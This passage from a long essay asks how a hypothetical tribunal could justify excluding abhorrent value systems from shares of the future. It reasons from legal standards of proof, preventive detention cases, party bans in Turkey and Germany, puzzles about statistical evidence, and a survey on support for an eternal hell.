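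The freedom to leave is a weak safeguard for the long-term future. Susan Moller Okin objected that girls who grow up in strict communities often can't leave in practice, because they lack the education or can't imagine another life. The problem would be much worse for someone born in a distant galaxy where followers of one value system controlled every ship. So a tribunal that followed Kukathas would have to ask whether people could actually leave, and might exclude communities that he would tolerate on Earth.

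### Holders, future holders and the doctrine

When a value system loses its share of the future, its present holders lose resources, a say over what happens and perhaps their standing among other people. Of those affected, they most resemble an accused person, since they can hear the charge, answer it and suffer from a mistake. They can also change their minds. If they sincerely give up the plan that made the system abhorrent, the reason for excluding them is gone, and continuing to exclude them would mean treating them as guilty because of views they no longer hold.

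A doctrine can't suffer, so it can't claim the protection of an accused person. But people can lose something when it disappears. Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that silencing an opinion robs the whole human race, because the opinion may be true, and even a false one helps people see why the truth is true. This is a strong argument for keeping a doctrine's books and letting people discuss them, but a much weaker one for giving its followers a galaxy, since a library takes almost no resources by comparison. Keeping only the books might still lose some knowledge, because people may not understand a way of life until they have seen someone live it.

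The possible future holders are the hardest to compare to a defendant. Some would exist anyway and might convert to the system later, and exclusion takes that option away from them. Others would exist only if the system received its share, and many philosophers deny that anyone can wrong a person who never exists. A total utilitarian would still count the absence of their happy lives as a loss of value, but that loss is not an injustice to a defendant.

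The difference affects how we calculate the threshold. The wrong done to present holders belongs in *e*, the cost of exclusion, while the lives that future holders would have led belong in *a*, the value of what an acceptable system would do. A judge who also adds those unborn people to *e*, as victims of the exclusion, counts them twice. There could be trillions of them for each present holder, so this mistake alone could push the threshold above 100 percent and make it impossible to exclude anyone.

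## Can a value system be excluded for harm it has not yet done?

Most decisions to exclude a value system would rest on a prediction of harm. Courts sometimes act on predictions too, though they usually require other grounds as well. They commit mentally ill people to hospital because those people may be dangerous, hold some sex offenders after their sentences end, and dissolve political parties that threaten democracy.

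### Committing people to hospital

In 1975, police in Texas arrested Frank Addington for threatening his mother, and she asked a court to commit him to a mental hospital indefinitely. Addington admitted that he was mentally ill but denied that he was probably dangerous. He argued that the state should have to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, but the Texas Supreme Court ruled that the balance of probabilities was enough. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the US Supreme Court rejected both standards and required clear and convincing evidence.

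The Court thought the balance of probabilities protected patients too little. That standard splits the risk of error about equally between the two sides, but a needless commitment takes away someone's freedom and may leave a lasting stigma, while the state gains nothing by confining people who are neither ill nor dangerous. Everyone behaves oddly at times, and the Court worried that a jury might commit someone over a few isolated incidents.

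The Court considered proof beyond reasonable doubt too demanding. Commitment isn't a punishment, and doctors, relatives and friends have continuing opportunities to notice a mistake. Releasing someone who is seriously ill is also bad for that person, whereas a guilty defendant benefits from acquittal, so the Court denied that it is "much better" for an ill person to go free than for a healthy one to be committed. Finally, psychiatric diagnosis is so uncertain that a state might never be able to prove beyond reasonable doubt that someone is ill and likely to be dangerous.

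Most of these arguments are about the costs of error. They imply a cost ratio above one but well below Blackstone's ten, which fits a standard between the other two. The argument from uncertainty is different, and weaker, because a needless commitment does the same harm whether diagnosis is easy or hard. The difficulty of diagnosis is therefore no reason to require less proof. If a high standard leaves many ill people without care, that harm belongs in the ratio as a cost of wrongful release. *Clear but Unconvincing*, an article on the case, argues that the Court should have required proof beyond reasonable doubt and left the unreliability of psychiatric opinion to experts and legislators.

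If a tribunal for value systems really considers a wrongful exclusion ten times as bad as a wrongful inclusion, it should exclude nobody until it has better evidence. This holds even though nobody can prove beyond reasonable doubt what a civilisation will do over a billion years. The same argument would be very tempting to the judges, who might accept a lower standard of proof because of that difficulty.

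### Holding offenders after their sentences

Leroy Hendricks sexually abused children in Kansas for decades. In 1965 a state hospital discharged him as safe, and he soon assaulted two more children. When he was about to leave prison in 1994, he told a jury that the only sure way to stop himself from abusing children again was "to die", and Kansas committed him under a new law as a "sexually violent predator".

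In *Kansas v. Hendricks* (1997), the US Supreme Court upheld the Kansas law by five votes to four. The majority said that dangerousness alone is ordinarily not enough to justify indefinite commitment. Kansas also had to show that Hendricks had a mental abnormality that made his behaviour difficult or impossible to control, and the law covered only people already charged with or convicted of a sexually violent offence. The Court treated his past crimes as evidence of what he might do next. It held that the commitment was not a second punishment, comparing it to quarantine for someone with an untreatable and highly contagious disease. Kansas could hold him for only a year at a time before it had to prove its whole case again beyond reasonable doubt.

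In *Kansas v. Crane* (2002), the US Supreme Court held that a state must prove that a person has serious difficulty controlling their behavior, though not a total lack of control. This requirement separates people like Hendricks from ordinary dangerous people, who can respond to the threat of punishment and change their minds. The law leaves ordinary dangerous people free until they commit a crime.

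Most people who hold an abhorrent value system would be ordinary in this sense. A church that planned to build a hell would have made a considered decision, and its members could change their minds. By the reasoning in *Hendricks*, the authorities should wait until the members do something wrong.

However, waiting makes sense only if someone can step in later. If the church builds its hell in a galaxy ten million light years away, the news will take ten million years to arrive, and help will take at least as long. The law of conspiracy may be a better model. People who agree to commit a murder and start preparing for it are already guilty of a crime, even if nobody has been hurt. A tribunal could likewise judge a church for voting for a hell and beginning to design it.

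### How sure must we be of how likely?

The jury in the Hendricks case had to be sure beyond reasonable doubt that he was "likely" to offend again. This test is less strict than it sounds because it combines two standards, one for how probable the future crime must be and one for how confident the jury must be about that probability. If "likely" means a 51 percent chance, juries could be certain of that figure and still expect 49 of every 100 people they committed not to offend again.

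Jellema's *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory* discusses two ways to understand the second standard. John Monahan and David Wexler, who drew the distinction in 1978, thought it could apply to the facts behind a prediction. Risk-assessment tools group people by factors such as age, diagnosis and criminal record. The state can prove beyond reasonable doubt that someone belongs to a group, even if only half of that group reoffend.

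The legal scholar Fredrick Vars applies the second standard to the prediction itself. Any estimate of risk has a margin of error, so a court that wants to be 90 percent confident that the true risk is above 50 percent needs an estimate somewhat higher than 50 percent. Vars calculated that a court using one real tool would need an estimate of at least 65 percent.

Christopher Slobogin, another legal scholar, calls the two-level standard a possible "sleight of hand", because it can make a low standard look like a high one. Vars's version also counts the same favour to the accused twice, by giving them the benefit of uncertainty about the risk when the cost ratio has already set the threshold. That uncertainty is as much a reason to think the risk is higher than the estimate as lower.

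Confidence in an estimate matters when more evidence may be on the way. Suppose the cost ratio is one, so the threshold is 50 percent, and two value systems are each 55 percent likely to be abhorrent. All the evidence is in for the first. For the second, a further inquiry is equally likely to move the probability to 30 or 80 percent. Excluding either system today has an expected cost of 0.45, counting each error as 1. An inquiry can't reduce that for the first system. For the second, the tribunal would include the system at 30 percent, with an expected cost of 0.3, or exclude it at 80 percent, with an expected cost of 0.2. The expected cost after an inquiry is therefore 0.25, which is 0.2 lower than excluding the system today, so the inquiry is worth doing if it costs less than 0.2.

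A tribunal that had to decide today should therefore treat the two systems alike. If it could wait, it should postpone only its decision about the second system.

### From 10 percent to 52 percent

Jellema also works through a full calculation of how likely "likely" should be. The example is an invented law under which a court can send repeat violent offenders to a treatment facility for up to two years. Leaving a harmless person free is the best outcome, with a value of 0, and leaving a dangerous person free is the worst, at −1. Detaining anyone has a cost, and detaining a harmless person costs twice as much as detaining a dangerous one. The four-outcome formula gives these thresholds for Jellema's first and second attempts:

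| | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless person left free | 0 | 0 |
| Dangerous person detained | −0.05 | −0.35 |
| Harmless person detained | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| Dangerous person left free | −1 | −1 |
| **Threshold** | **about 10%** | **52%** |

In the first attempt, the threshold is 0.1 / (0.95 + 0.1), or about 9.5 percent. Jellema rejects this as far too low, because it would allow a court to detain people on the slightest suspicion. The most likely mistake is the assumption that leaving a dangerous person free is ten times as bad as detaining a harmless one. That ratio came from a remark by Monahan comparing three days in hospital with a killing, but the law Jellema considers allows two years of detention, and many violent crimes are much less serious than murder. Raising the weight given to a needless detention to 0.7 makes the threshold 0.7 / (0.65 + 0.7), or 52 percent,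 which Jellema finds more reasonable.

Jellema may be revising an estimate or choosing values to get a preferred answer. In one respect the change corrects a mistake, because Monahan's remark doesn't fit a two-year detention. That objection to the first set of values would have been just as good if the first threshold had looked reasonable.

The objection shows that 0.1 is too low, but it doesn't establish that 0.7 is right. Jellema describes a needless detention as "slightly less bad" than leaving a dangerous person free, which could just as well mean 0.9 times as bad. If a correct detention is still half as bad as a needless one, 0.9 gives a threshold of 62 percent and 0.5 gives 40 percent. Someone could also scale up Monahan's comparison from three days to two years, which is about 243 times as long. If the harm grows in proportion to the time, one needless detention is as bad as 24 killings,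 and no probability of violence would justify detaining anyone.

Jellema seems to have settled on 0.7 because it gives roughly 50 percent, the standard Jellema had set out to justify. The article is open about this, since its method, reflective equilibrium, lets judgements about the result correct the assumptions. Jellema can also draw on experience, because courts have detained people for centuries and we have some idea of what detention does to someone. Nobody has excluded a value system from a galaxy, so a feeling that 10 percent is "far too low" for that would have much less experience to support it. One precaution would be to have people estimate the costs separately, without knowing what threshold their estimates will produce.

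### What a correct detention costs

Jellema gives a correct detention a negative value to represent the harm of the detention itself. The formula already includes the benefit of stopping a violent crime, because it compares detaining a dangerous person with the much worse result of leaving them free.

Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson, legal scholars cited in *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory*, argue that courts can't ignore the harm preventive detention does to the person detained. When a court punishes a guilty person, it may be able to disregard the harm to them, because in theory they deserve it. A person in preventive detention has done nothing to deserve it, even if the prediction is correct, so the court is sacrificing their welfare for the public good.

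If Jellema had set the cost of a correct detention at zero and kept the other revised values, the threshold would have been 41 percent instead of 52.

It can matter much more on the rights-based view. There, the threshold was 85 percent if exclusion wronged only the holders of acceptable systems. If exclusion also wrongs the holders of an abhorrent system, but only a tenth as much, the threshold rises to 93 percent. If it wrongs them 18 percent as much, the threshold reaches 100 percent, and no amount of evidence justifies exclusion.

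A tribunal could reduce the harm to the group by taking away only what makes it dangerous. People in quarantine lose their freedom of movement, but they don't deserve bad food or insults. Similarly, people whose plans for a galaxy were frightening could still have comfortable homes, a vote on local matters and whatever else they needed for a good life.

### Banning a political party

Banning a political party is the closest thing in existing law to excluding a value system, because a court has to judge the party by what it wants to do with power.

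Refah Partisi (the Welfare Party), an Islamist party in Turkey, won about 22 percent of the vote in 1995 and led a coalition government from 1996 to 1997. Turkey's Constitutional Court dissolved it in January 1998, and Refah appealed to the European Court of Human Rights. According to ICNL's summary of the case, *Refah Partisi (the Welfare Party) and Others v. Turkey*, three of the seven judges who first heard it in 2001 thought the measures against the party were disproportionate, but all 17 judges of the Grand Chamber upheld them in 2003.

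The Grand Chamber said that only "convincing and compelling reasons" could justify restricting a party. It looked for three things:

- plausible evidence that the risk to democracy was sufficiently imminent
- acts and speeches that could fairly be attributed to the party as a whole
- a clear picture, from those acts and speeches, of a planned society incompatible with democracy

Refah's constitution and its coalition programme contained nothing objectionable. The evidence came from its leaders' speeches, some several years old. The Court accepted this evidence because parties in the past had hidden their aims until they took power. Refah had expelled some of the speakers, but only after the case began, and the Court agreed with the Turkish judges that it had done so to avoid dissolution. Refah pointed out that in a year of government it had never introduced a law based on sharia. The Court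 replied that Refah could hardly have been expected to do so while sharing power with a centre-right partner.

Refah's popularity counted against it. A January 1997 poll put the party at 38 percent and forecast 67 percent at an election about four years later, which suggested that it might soon govern alone. The Court held that a state needn't wait for a party to seize power and start carrying out its plans before it intervenes, if the danger is well established and imminent.

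The Court objected in part to a plan for a "plurality of legal systems", in which people would live under the rules of their own religion. It thought this would discriminate between citizens and leave nobody to guarantee their individual rights. Dividing the future between value systems could produce a very similar arrangement, with each group living by its own rules in its own galaxies. A tribunal that followed *Refah* closely might have to object to the whole division unless some common authority protected the people inside each group.

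Some of Refah's former members, including Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, stayed in politics after the ban and helped found a new party that won the general election in November 2002, three months before the Grand Chamber ruled. Some people think the ban made them more moderate, while others think it was pointless or came too early. Nobody can check what Refah would have done if it had governed alone in 1998.

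Germany's Federal Constitutional Court applies a slightly different test. The German constitution outlaws parties that seek to undermine or abolish the free democratic order. In 2017, the court considered whether to ban the National Democratic Party (NPD), a far-right party that wanted an authoritarian state for an ethnically defined people. The judges found that the party's aims violated human dignity and that it was working systematically towards them. They still refused to ban it, because there were no weighty, concrete signs that it could succeed. It had fewer than 6,000 members and no seats in any state parliament. When the same court banned the Communist Party in 1956, it did not require any prospect of success.

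The new requirement makes sense in decision theory, where the expected harm from a party depends on both its aims and its chance of gaining power. If judges are 99 percent sure that a party would abolish democracy if it could, but the party has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being able to, the probability of that harm is about 0.1 percent.

The NPD's defence, that it was too weak to achieve its aims, wouldn't protect a weak value system that was asking for a share of the future, because the share would give it the power it lacked. Even a group of six thousand people could do a great deal of harm if it controlled a galaxy. A tribunal could accept this defence only for groups that had no realistic way of getting resources, and it wouldn't need to exclude those groups.

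### The case against the AfD

Alternative for Germany (AfD), a much larger far-right party, clearly has the potential that the NPD lacked, so the main dispute is about its aims.

As of early December 2026, nobody had asked Germany's Constitutional Court to ban the AfD. Only the federal government and the two chambers of parliament can make that request. The domestic intelligence agency classified the whole party as extremist in May 2025, saying that its character violated human dignity. The party challenged the classification in a Cologne administrative court, which largely sided with it in an interim ruling on February 26, 2026. The Bayerische Staatszeitung reports that the main hearing is due to begin on March 10, 2027, and that many conservative ministers don't want to discuss a ban before the court decides. The federal interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, says the way to get rid of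 the AfD is to govern well, not to ban it.

Supporters of a ban on the AfD think the evidence is already strong enough. In June, the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a civil liberties group, published a report of about 1,500 pages that found the party unconstitutional (*Bundestagsabgeordnete drängen nach Gutachten auf AfD-Verbotsprüfung*, 2026). In August, at least 1,051 lawyers signed an open letter calling for immediate proceedings (n-tv, *Über 1000 Juristen fordern Verbotsverfahren gegen die AfD*, 2026).

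On December 8, the parliament of Saxony-Anhalt elected Ulrich Siegmund as the first AfD head of a state government. Rhein-Zeitung's *Mehrere Bundesländer wollen Aussichten für AfD-Verbot prüfen* (2026) reports that, at the same time, ten of Germany's 16 states called for an examination of a possible ban, with no conclusion fixed in advance. Clasmann and Melcher (2026) explain in *Rückt ein AfD-Verbotsverfahren näher?* that a working group of federal and state officials is to collect evidence first.

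As a party grows, the danger becomes more imminent, but a ban also does more damage. Banning the NPD would have upset a few thousand members, while banning the AfD would take away the party that millions of voters chose. Correctiv's *Debatte um AfD-Verbot* reports a May 2026 poll in which 47 percent of respondents opposed a ban and 38 percent supported one. In the model for value systems, this is a rise in *e*, the cost of exclusion. If *e* rises faster than the probability of harm, a state that waits for better evidence may never have enough to meet the rising threshold.

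Germany also has measures short of a ban. After the NPD judgment, parliament changed the constitution so that the court could cut off public funding to a party with unconstitutional aims even if the party had no prospect of achieving them. In 2024 the court cut off funding to the NPD's successor for six years. The federal parliament has also recently approved a bill that would let intelligence agencies limit their cooperation with a state if sharing information would seriously damage security. Such measures do less harm than a ban if they turn out to be mistaken, so they can rest on weaker evidence.

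### What a tribunal could borrow

Periodic review would suit value systems well. In Jellema's example, suppose that regular reviews released wrongly detained people halfway through their time, reducing the harm of a needless detention from 0.7 to 0.35. If nothing else changed, the threshold for detention would fall from 52 to 35 percent. A tribunal that reviewed its exclusions could also act on somewhat weaker evidence, because it could correct some of its mistakes.

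A tribunal can reverse an exclusion only if there is still something to give back. If it gave the excluded system's galaxies to a rival, it probably couldn't return them a thousand years later, so it would have to keep them in reserve. This might sacrifice surprisingly little, since the expansion of the universe puts only about one in five billion of the reachable galaxies out of reach each year. Over a thousand years, a reserved share would shrink by roughly one five-millionth.

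Kansas law makes the state prove its case again each year, and a tribunal should require the same for exclusions. If the excluded group had to prove that it had become safe, most exclusions would probably last forever. In *Addington*, the Court relied on doctors, relatives and friends to notice mistakes. But an excluded value system might be surrounded by rivals who were glad to see it gone, so someone would have to be assigned to argue for its return.

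Evidence of conduct is also useful for judging value systems. Hendricks's record and the speeches of Refah's leaders were better evidence of future conduct than any official programme. The most useful evidence about a value system might be how its holders treat those already in their power, such as children, prisoners, animals and members who want to leave.

Bad conduct would usually give a tribunal stronger evidence than good conduct. Suppose that, while others are watching, 1 percent of acceptable groups and 10 percent of abhorrent ones abuse people in their power. Abuse is then fairly strong evidence that a group is abhorrent, because abhorrent groups are ten times as likely to commit it. Good behaviour is weak evidence that a group is acceptable, because 99 percent of acceptable groups and 90 percent of abhorrent ones would behave well. A group that started with a 20 percent chance of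 being abhorrent would rise to 71 percent after an abuse but fall only to 19 percent after good behaviour. Refah's quiet year in a coalition was weak evidence for the same reason.

A tribunal can't predict the harm a value system will do in the way researchers predict reoffending. Researchers build risk-assessment tools by following large numbers of released offenders for several years and counting how many offend again. Vars could work out that one tool needed an estimate of 65 percent only because researchers had measured its accuracy. No value system has ever received a galaxy, so there are no outcomes to count and no margin of error to calculate. A tribunal might still say that a group was 65 percent likely to do something abhorrent, but it should present the figure as a judgement about the group's plans and conduct, not as a measurement.

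## Can a value system be excluded because of the group it belongs to?

There are no data on how often value systems misuse galaxies, but people can count how many members of a religion say they want evil people tortured, or how many regimes with a similar ideology have committed massacres. A tribunal could use such counts to estimate the danger from a claimant without examining the claimant. Courts are often reluctant to decide cases this way, even when the estimate is high.

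### Gatecrashers, prisoners and a blue bus

Three standard cases show the problem. In one, from L. Jonathan Cohen (1977), 1,000 people watch a rodeo but only 499 of them paid. Nobody kept receipts, so the only evidence against any spectator is the 50.1 percent chance that a person picked at random is a gatecrasher. That just meets the civil standard of proof, so the organisers could apparently win a suit against every spectator, including the 499 who paid.

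Charles Nesson's prison case (1979) raises the probability of guilt to the level expected in a criminal trial. In a common version, 99 of the 100 prisoners in a yard attack a guard. The other took no part, but nobody can tell which prisoner that was. Each prisoner is 99 percent likely to be guilty, well above the 91 percent threshold that Blackstone's ratio implies, yet most people think it would be wrong to convict any of them on this evidence alone.

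The blue bus case, which Laurence Tribe made famous in 1971, comes from a real lawsuit. In *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?*, the philosopher Martin Smith describes how a Massachusetts driver swerved into a parked car in 1941 to avoid an oncoming bus. Nobody got a clear look at the bus, but only one company ran a line on that street. The state's highest court accepted that "mathematical chances" might favour the driver's claim but still ruled against her. In Tribe's version, the bus is blue and the defendant operates 80 percent of the blue buses in town.

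*Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) compares evidence that a company owns 70 percent of the buses with testimony from a witness who is right about 70 percent of the time. The risk of error is the same, but courts typically accept the testimony and reject the market-share evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such puzzles a key challenge for the view that standards of proof are probabilities. If a 99 percent probability of guilt isn't enough to convict a prisoner, a rule that only compares a probability with a threshold must be leaving something out.

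The same reluctance appears outside courts. In one of Smith's examples, 100 people carry televisions out of a shop during a riot, and only one of them has paid. Smith thinks we would wrong Joe, one of the 100, by believing even privately that he is a thief, though we might justifiably believe that he very probably is. A tribunal that excludes claimants once the probability that they are abhorrent reaches 10 percent doesn't have to believe that they are, so it might avoid that wrong. But an excluded claimant would still lose a share of the future because of what other members of the group think.

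### What is wrong with the evidence?

Thomson (1986) argued that evidence against an individual needs an appropriate causal connection to what that individual is supposed to have done. A passing bus causes a witness to see it, but an accident doesn't cause a bus company's market share. The evidence can also be a cause of the act, as when a motive leads to a crime. It is hard to say which connections are appropriate. For example, each of the 99 guilty prisoners helped to cause the count of 99, but the count doesn't show who they are.

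Enoch and colleagues ask what the court would have believed if the defendant had been innocent. They call a belief "sensitive" when you probably wouldn't hold it if it were false. Suppose you have a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning. Before you see the results, you don't know that you have lost. After you read the winning numbers in a newspaper, you do know, even if there is a one-in-a-million chance that the paper made a mistake and you have won. If your ticket had won, the newspaper would probably have printed its numbers, but the odds would have been the same. Likewise, if another company's bus had caused the accident, the witness would probably have said so, but the market shares wouldn't have changed.

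Enoch and colleagues don't think the law should care about sensitivity for its own sake. They imagine choosing a legal system for your children. One system convicts only on sensitive evidence, while the other also accepts evidence that isn't sensitive but convicts fewer innocent people. They say choosing the first would be a kind of fetishism, a charge they repeat in *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*. They think courts should worry about incentives instead. If 98 percent of the people at a stadium are gatecrashers and courts convict on that figure, John will be convicted for attending whether or not he buys a ticket, so the threat of conviction gives him no reason to buy one.

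Smith's own proposal is that evidence is good enough only if its being misleading would need explaining, which depends on what is normal rather than what is frequent. If an eyewitness names the wrong bus company, there must be some explanation, such as a lie, a hallucination or a fake logo. But if a court convicts the one innocent prisoner, there is nothing to explain, because somebody had to be the exception. Enoch and colleagues find the idea promising, but complain that nobody has a clear account of which mistakes need explaining. They also doubt that the distinction should matter to the law, since a mistake harms its victim just as much either way.

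Other philosophers hold that proving a claim means ruling out the relevant ways it could be false. For Georgi Gardiner, these include the most common ways that claims of that kind turn out to be wrong. A company's market share does nothing to rule out that the bus belonged to the other company. Sarah Moss holds that a civil court must know that the defendant is probably liable, so a high probability isn't enough by itself. Pardo thinks both accounts come closer than most to how trials work, but objects that they demand too much from the side with the burden of proof. An American civil court only has to find that side's explanation better than its opponent's.

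The likelihood ratio offers a simpler explanation. Cheng (2013), in *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof*, suggests that civil courts start every case at even odds and ask which side's story makes the evidence more likely. A company with 80 percent of the blue buses has that share whether or not one of its buses caused this accident, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 and the claim fails. A gatecrashing claim against a rodeo spectator would fail for the same reason, even if 999 of the 1,000 spectators had crashed the gate. This fits what courts do, but as Cheng acknowledges, a court that starts every case at even odds discards the information in base rates such as market share.

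Perhaps the reluctance to rely on statistical evidence is a mistake. Krauss (2022), in *Statistical Evidence*, doubts that appeals to knowledge or belief neatly show that such evidence is insufficient. Real courts are also less consistent than the puzzles suggest. In 1980, a Michigan court held the rental company Hertz liable for damage done by a yellow truck with a Hertz logo because Hertz owned 90 percent of such trucks, though Smith doubts that this evidence was purely statistical. In 2016, the US Supreme Court let workers at a Tyson Foods plant use an average from a sample of employees to show how long each worker had spent putting on protective gear.

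Pardo had used the Tyson case against the sensitivity account. Enoch and Spectre defended the account in *Sensitivity, safety, and the law* (2019). According to Pardo, they replied that it was about cases like the blue bus, not about all statistics. In a 2026 survey of the field, Pardo finds no consensus on any solution and thinks there is no real paradox. American law draws no general line between statistical and other evidence. The famous cases also leave out too much for anyone to decide them, including evidence that someone would request in a real lawsuit, such as the bus company's timetable.

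### A survey about hell

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* contains figures that a tribunal might be tempted to use. It reports a survey of 3,082 adults in six countries about extreme, eternal punishment. The final sample was the 1,084 who passed two attention checks, said they had answered honestly, gave a plausible age and didn't badly contradict themselves about how many people deserve happiness and how many deserve endless pain.

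The main measure is the share of people who gave three consistent answers in favour of an eternal hell. It was 11 to 14 percent in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and 19 to 25 percent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

Suppose a tribunal treated everyone who gave those answers as abhorrent and knew only each claimant's nationality. The thresholds for suffering-focused views ranged from 0.1 to 10 percent, depending on how well safeguards worked. With any threshold in that range, the tribunal would exclude all six populations, although at least three quarters of the respondents in every country did not give these answers. In a country where 11 percent gave them, it would exclude about eight people who hadn't given them for each one who had.

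This result is much more secure at a threshold of 0.1 percent than at 10 percent. All six populations would exceed 0.1 percent even if very few of these respondents would really build a hell. For all six to exceed 10 percent, at least nine in ten of the respondents in the countries with the lowest rates would have to mean their answer. The result also depends on how the question is worded. When the survey asked whether people would themselves create a system of endless pain if they could, the consistent answers in the United States, Britain and Pakistan fell to between 7 and 11 percent, so at least one of those countries would pass a 10 percent test.

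According to the essay, all these figures should be treated with caution because people give unreliable answers to abstract hypotheticals. Some participants may have answered quickly to earn more per hour, and may have meant only that they strongly disapprove of evil. Translation may also have changed the meaning of some words. In Pakistan, the least reliable sample, only 13 percent of participants met the conditions for inclusion. Of those, 51 percent agreed with creating a hell, but only 25 percent also said that the worst people should suffer forever, and 10.5 percent said in addition that at least 1 percent of humanity deserved it.

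Comparisons between countries are especially unreliable because the online samples weren't representative. According to the essay's notes, one recruitment firm supplied the British and American samples, and another supplied those from the other four countries. In the United States, where the authors could compare the two firms, 39 percent of the first firm's respondents were atheist or agnostic, against about 14 percent of the second's. Some of the gap between countries might therefore come from differences in who signs up for each firm's surveys.

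Even taken at face value, nationality is weak evidence. The odds that a respondent gave all three answers ranged from about 0.12 in the lowest-rate country to 0.33 in the highest, less than a threefold difference. The low threshold causes most of the exclusion. To get below 0.1 percent, a claimant from the lowest-rate country would need evidence about 120 times as likely if they were harmless as if they were dangerous, and a claimant from the highest-rate country would need evidence about 330 times as likely. Few people could produce either. Someone from a country the survey didn't cover would presumably fare little better.

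### Which group?

People belong to other groups besides their nation. A Turkish doctor is probably also a Muslim and perhaps a Sufi, and Turks, doctors, Muslims and Sufis could each have a different rate of abhorrent views. Choosing which group's rate to use is called the reference-class problem.

The survey data show how much the choice of grouping matters. The share of people who consistently wanted to create a hell was higher in China than in Britain, although most people in both countries are atheist or agnostic and a tribunal that grouped people by religion might expect similar shares. Pakistan's share was about the same as that of the United States and Britain, at least among the few Pakistanis whose answers were usable, even though its results in the World Values Survey look alarming. Over 90 percent of people there said that religion is always right when it conflicts with science,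 and that their own religion is the only acceptable one.

Doctrines have the same problem. Suppose a Christian church teaches that God eventually saves everyone. If a tribunal groups its doctrine with all other Christian doctrines, the group includes that of Thomas Aquinas, who wrote that the blessed in heaven would see the sufferings of the damned perfectly and rejoice. If the tribunal groups it only with other doctrines of universal salvation, it looks harmless, because none of them includes an eternal hell.

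Narrower groups contain fewer cases to count. The narrowest contains only the church itself, which has never controlled a galaxy, so it provides no relevant cases. Somebody has to decide how narrow the group should be, and no formula settles this. A hostile judge who could choose among hundreds of groups would almost always find one with a rate above the threshold, particularly if the threshold was 0.1 percent. Fixing the groups in advance would make this abuse harder, but it wouldn't show that the chosen groups were the right ones.

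Enoch and colleagues set the problem aside because it arguably affects eyewitnesses too. A witness who identifies 70 percent of buses correctly might indeed do much worse at night, but a court can test the witness on a dark road. Nobody can run a similar test to find out whether a church will behave more like other Christian churches or more like other universalist ones.

### Reading the doctrine

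In the prison case, the court's only evidence is the number of attackers, because the attack is over and nobody can identify them. A doctrine is much easier to examine, because anyone can read its texts, listen to its preachers and ask its followers what they would do if they controlled a galaxy.

Suppose a judge reads a church's creed and finds an order to build a hell. This is good evidence on all the main accounts of what is wrong with the blue bus case:

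- **Causes:** the order could cause the church's followers to build a hell, much as a motive can cause a crime.
- **Sensitivity:** if the creed had contained no such order, the judge probably wouldn't have found one. The rate of hell answers in the church's home country would have been the same either way.
- **Normalcy:** if the followers received a galaxy and built no hell, there would have to be some explanation.
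- **Relevant alternatives:** a careful reading can rule out innocent possibilities, for example that the hell is only a metaphor.

So people who disagree about why the bus company should win can agree that a tribunal should read the creed.

Anyone judging a value system by its texts would have to read them carefully. The Bible and the Quran both describe hell at length, but according to the essay no serious theologian has ever proposed that humans build one, and most believers would regard the attempt as blasphemy, because judgement belongs to God. A judge who condemned a church because its scripture describes hell would be relying on something it shares with thousands of harmless churches, which is little better than relying on a market share.

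Even a clear order in the creed doesn't prove what each member believes. Some people may have joined for the choir. If the tribunal is deciding whether the church as a body should receive a galaxy, the creed and the governing council are what matter. If it is deciding whether one member should have a personal share, the membership list puts that member back in the prison yard. (Refugee law has to deal with a similar question about people who belonged to violent organisations.)

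The argument from incentives also counts against using nationality. People can't choose where they were born, so a rule based on birthplace gives them no reason to abandon an abhorrent plan, whereas a rule based on doctrine does if they hear about it in time. If they don't hear about the rule in time, then by the reasoning of Enoch and colleagues there may be no practical reason left to ignore the statistics. They also suggest that some decisions about allocating resources don't make people suspicious of statistics, and dividing up galaxies might be one of them.

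Many people would still feel that it is unjust to exclude someone because of their compatriots' opinions. Enoch and colleagues reject a similar complaint about courts, that convicting on statistics punishes people for belonging to a group. They reply that the court punishes the defendant for the crime, whatever the evidence. This reply is less convincing for exclusion, because a claimant whom the tribunal excludes for their nationality has done nothing wrong and may not even be planning to.

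Still, ignoring base rates would lead to more mistakes, and the victims of a hell would suffer just as much however respectable the judges' evidence was. The tribunal should use a group's rate as a starting probability, then revise it by examining the claimant. Asking a few questions takes little effort compared with the harm of losing a share of the future. If the tribunal had no way to learn more and no time to wait, the group's rate would be the best guide available, but the tribunal could justify relying on it alone only if it had tried to learn more.

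### The record of similar ideologies

Someone might reply that an ideology's history is more than a statistic, because Hitler's and Stalin's beliefs surely help to explain why their regimes killed so many people. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* concludes that fanaticism was a major driver of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800.

Cheng's account of medical evidence supports this reply. Courts that reject market shares as evidence will accept, and sometimes require, studies showing that people exposed to a chemical fall ill more often. They do so because a well-conducted study is much more likely to find extra illness if the chemical is harmful than if it is harmless, so the likelihood ratio is well above 1. Similarly, a history of massacres is more likely if an ideology drives people to violence than if it doesn't.

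But a study of this kind shows only that the chemical can cause the disease. Patients who sue must still show that they were exposed to it and that it caused their own illness. Similarly, a tribunal would have to show that the claimant shares whatever made the earlier movements murderous, and a shared name isn't enough. The Khmer Rouge called themselves communists, but so do parties in the Indian state of Kerala that have governed after winning elections and left office when they lost. The essay's three traits (absolute certainty, hatred of an out-group and a willingness to use any means) are more plausible causes than the name, and a tribunal could look for them directly.

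The evidence that these traits cause atrocities is also weaker than that from a good medical study. The essay lists other causes, including political instability, power struggles and leaders' personalities. It treats Korea as something like a natural experiment, because the country split in the mid-twentieth century and the South is now more than 20 times richer, while the North runs political prison camps. The comparison is striking, but it covers only one pair of countries, and the essay acknowledges that they differ in more than ideology. Classifying the atrocities also took judgement. Two of the ten, the First World War and King Leopold's rule in the Congo, are classed as non-fanatical, but according to the essay nationalism and colonial racism played some part in them, so a looser definition of fanaticism could include all ten.

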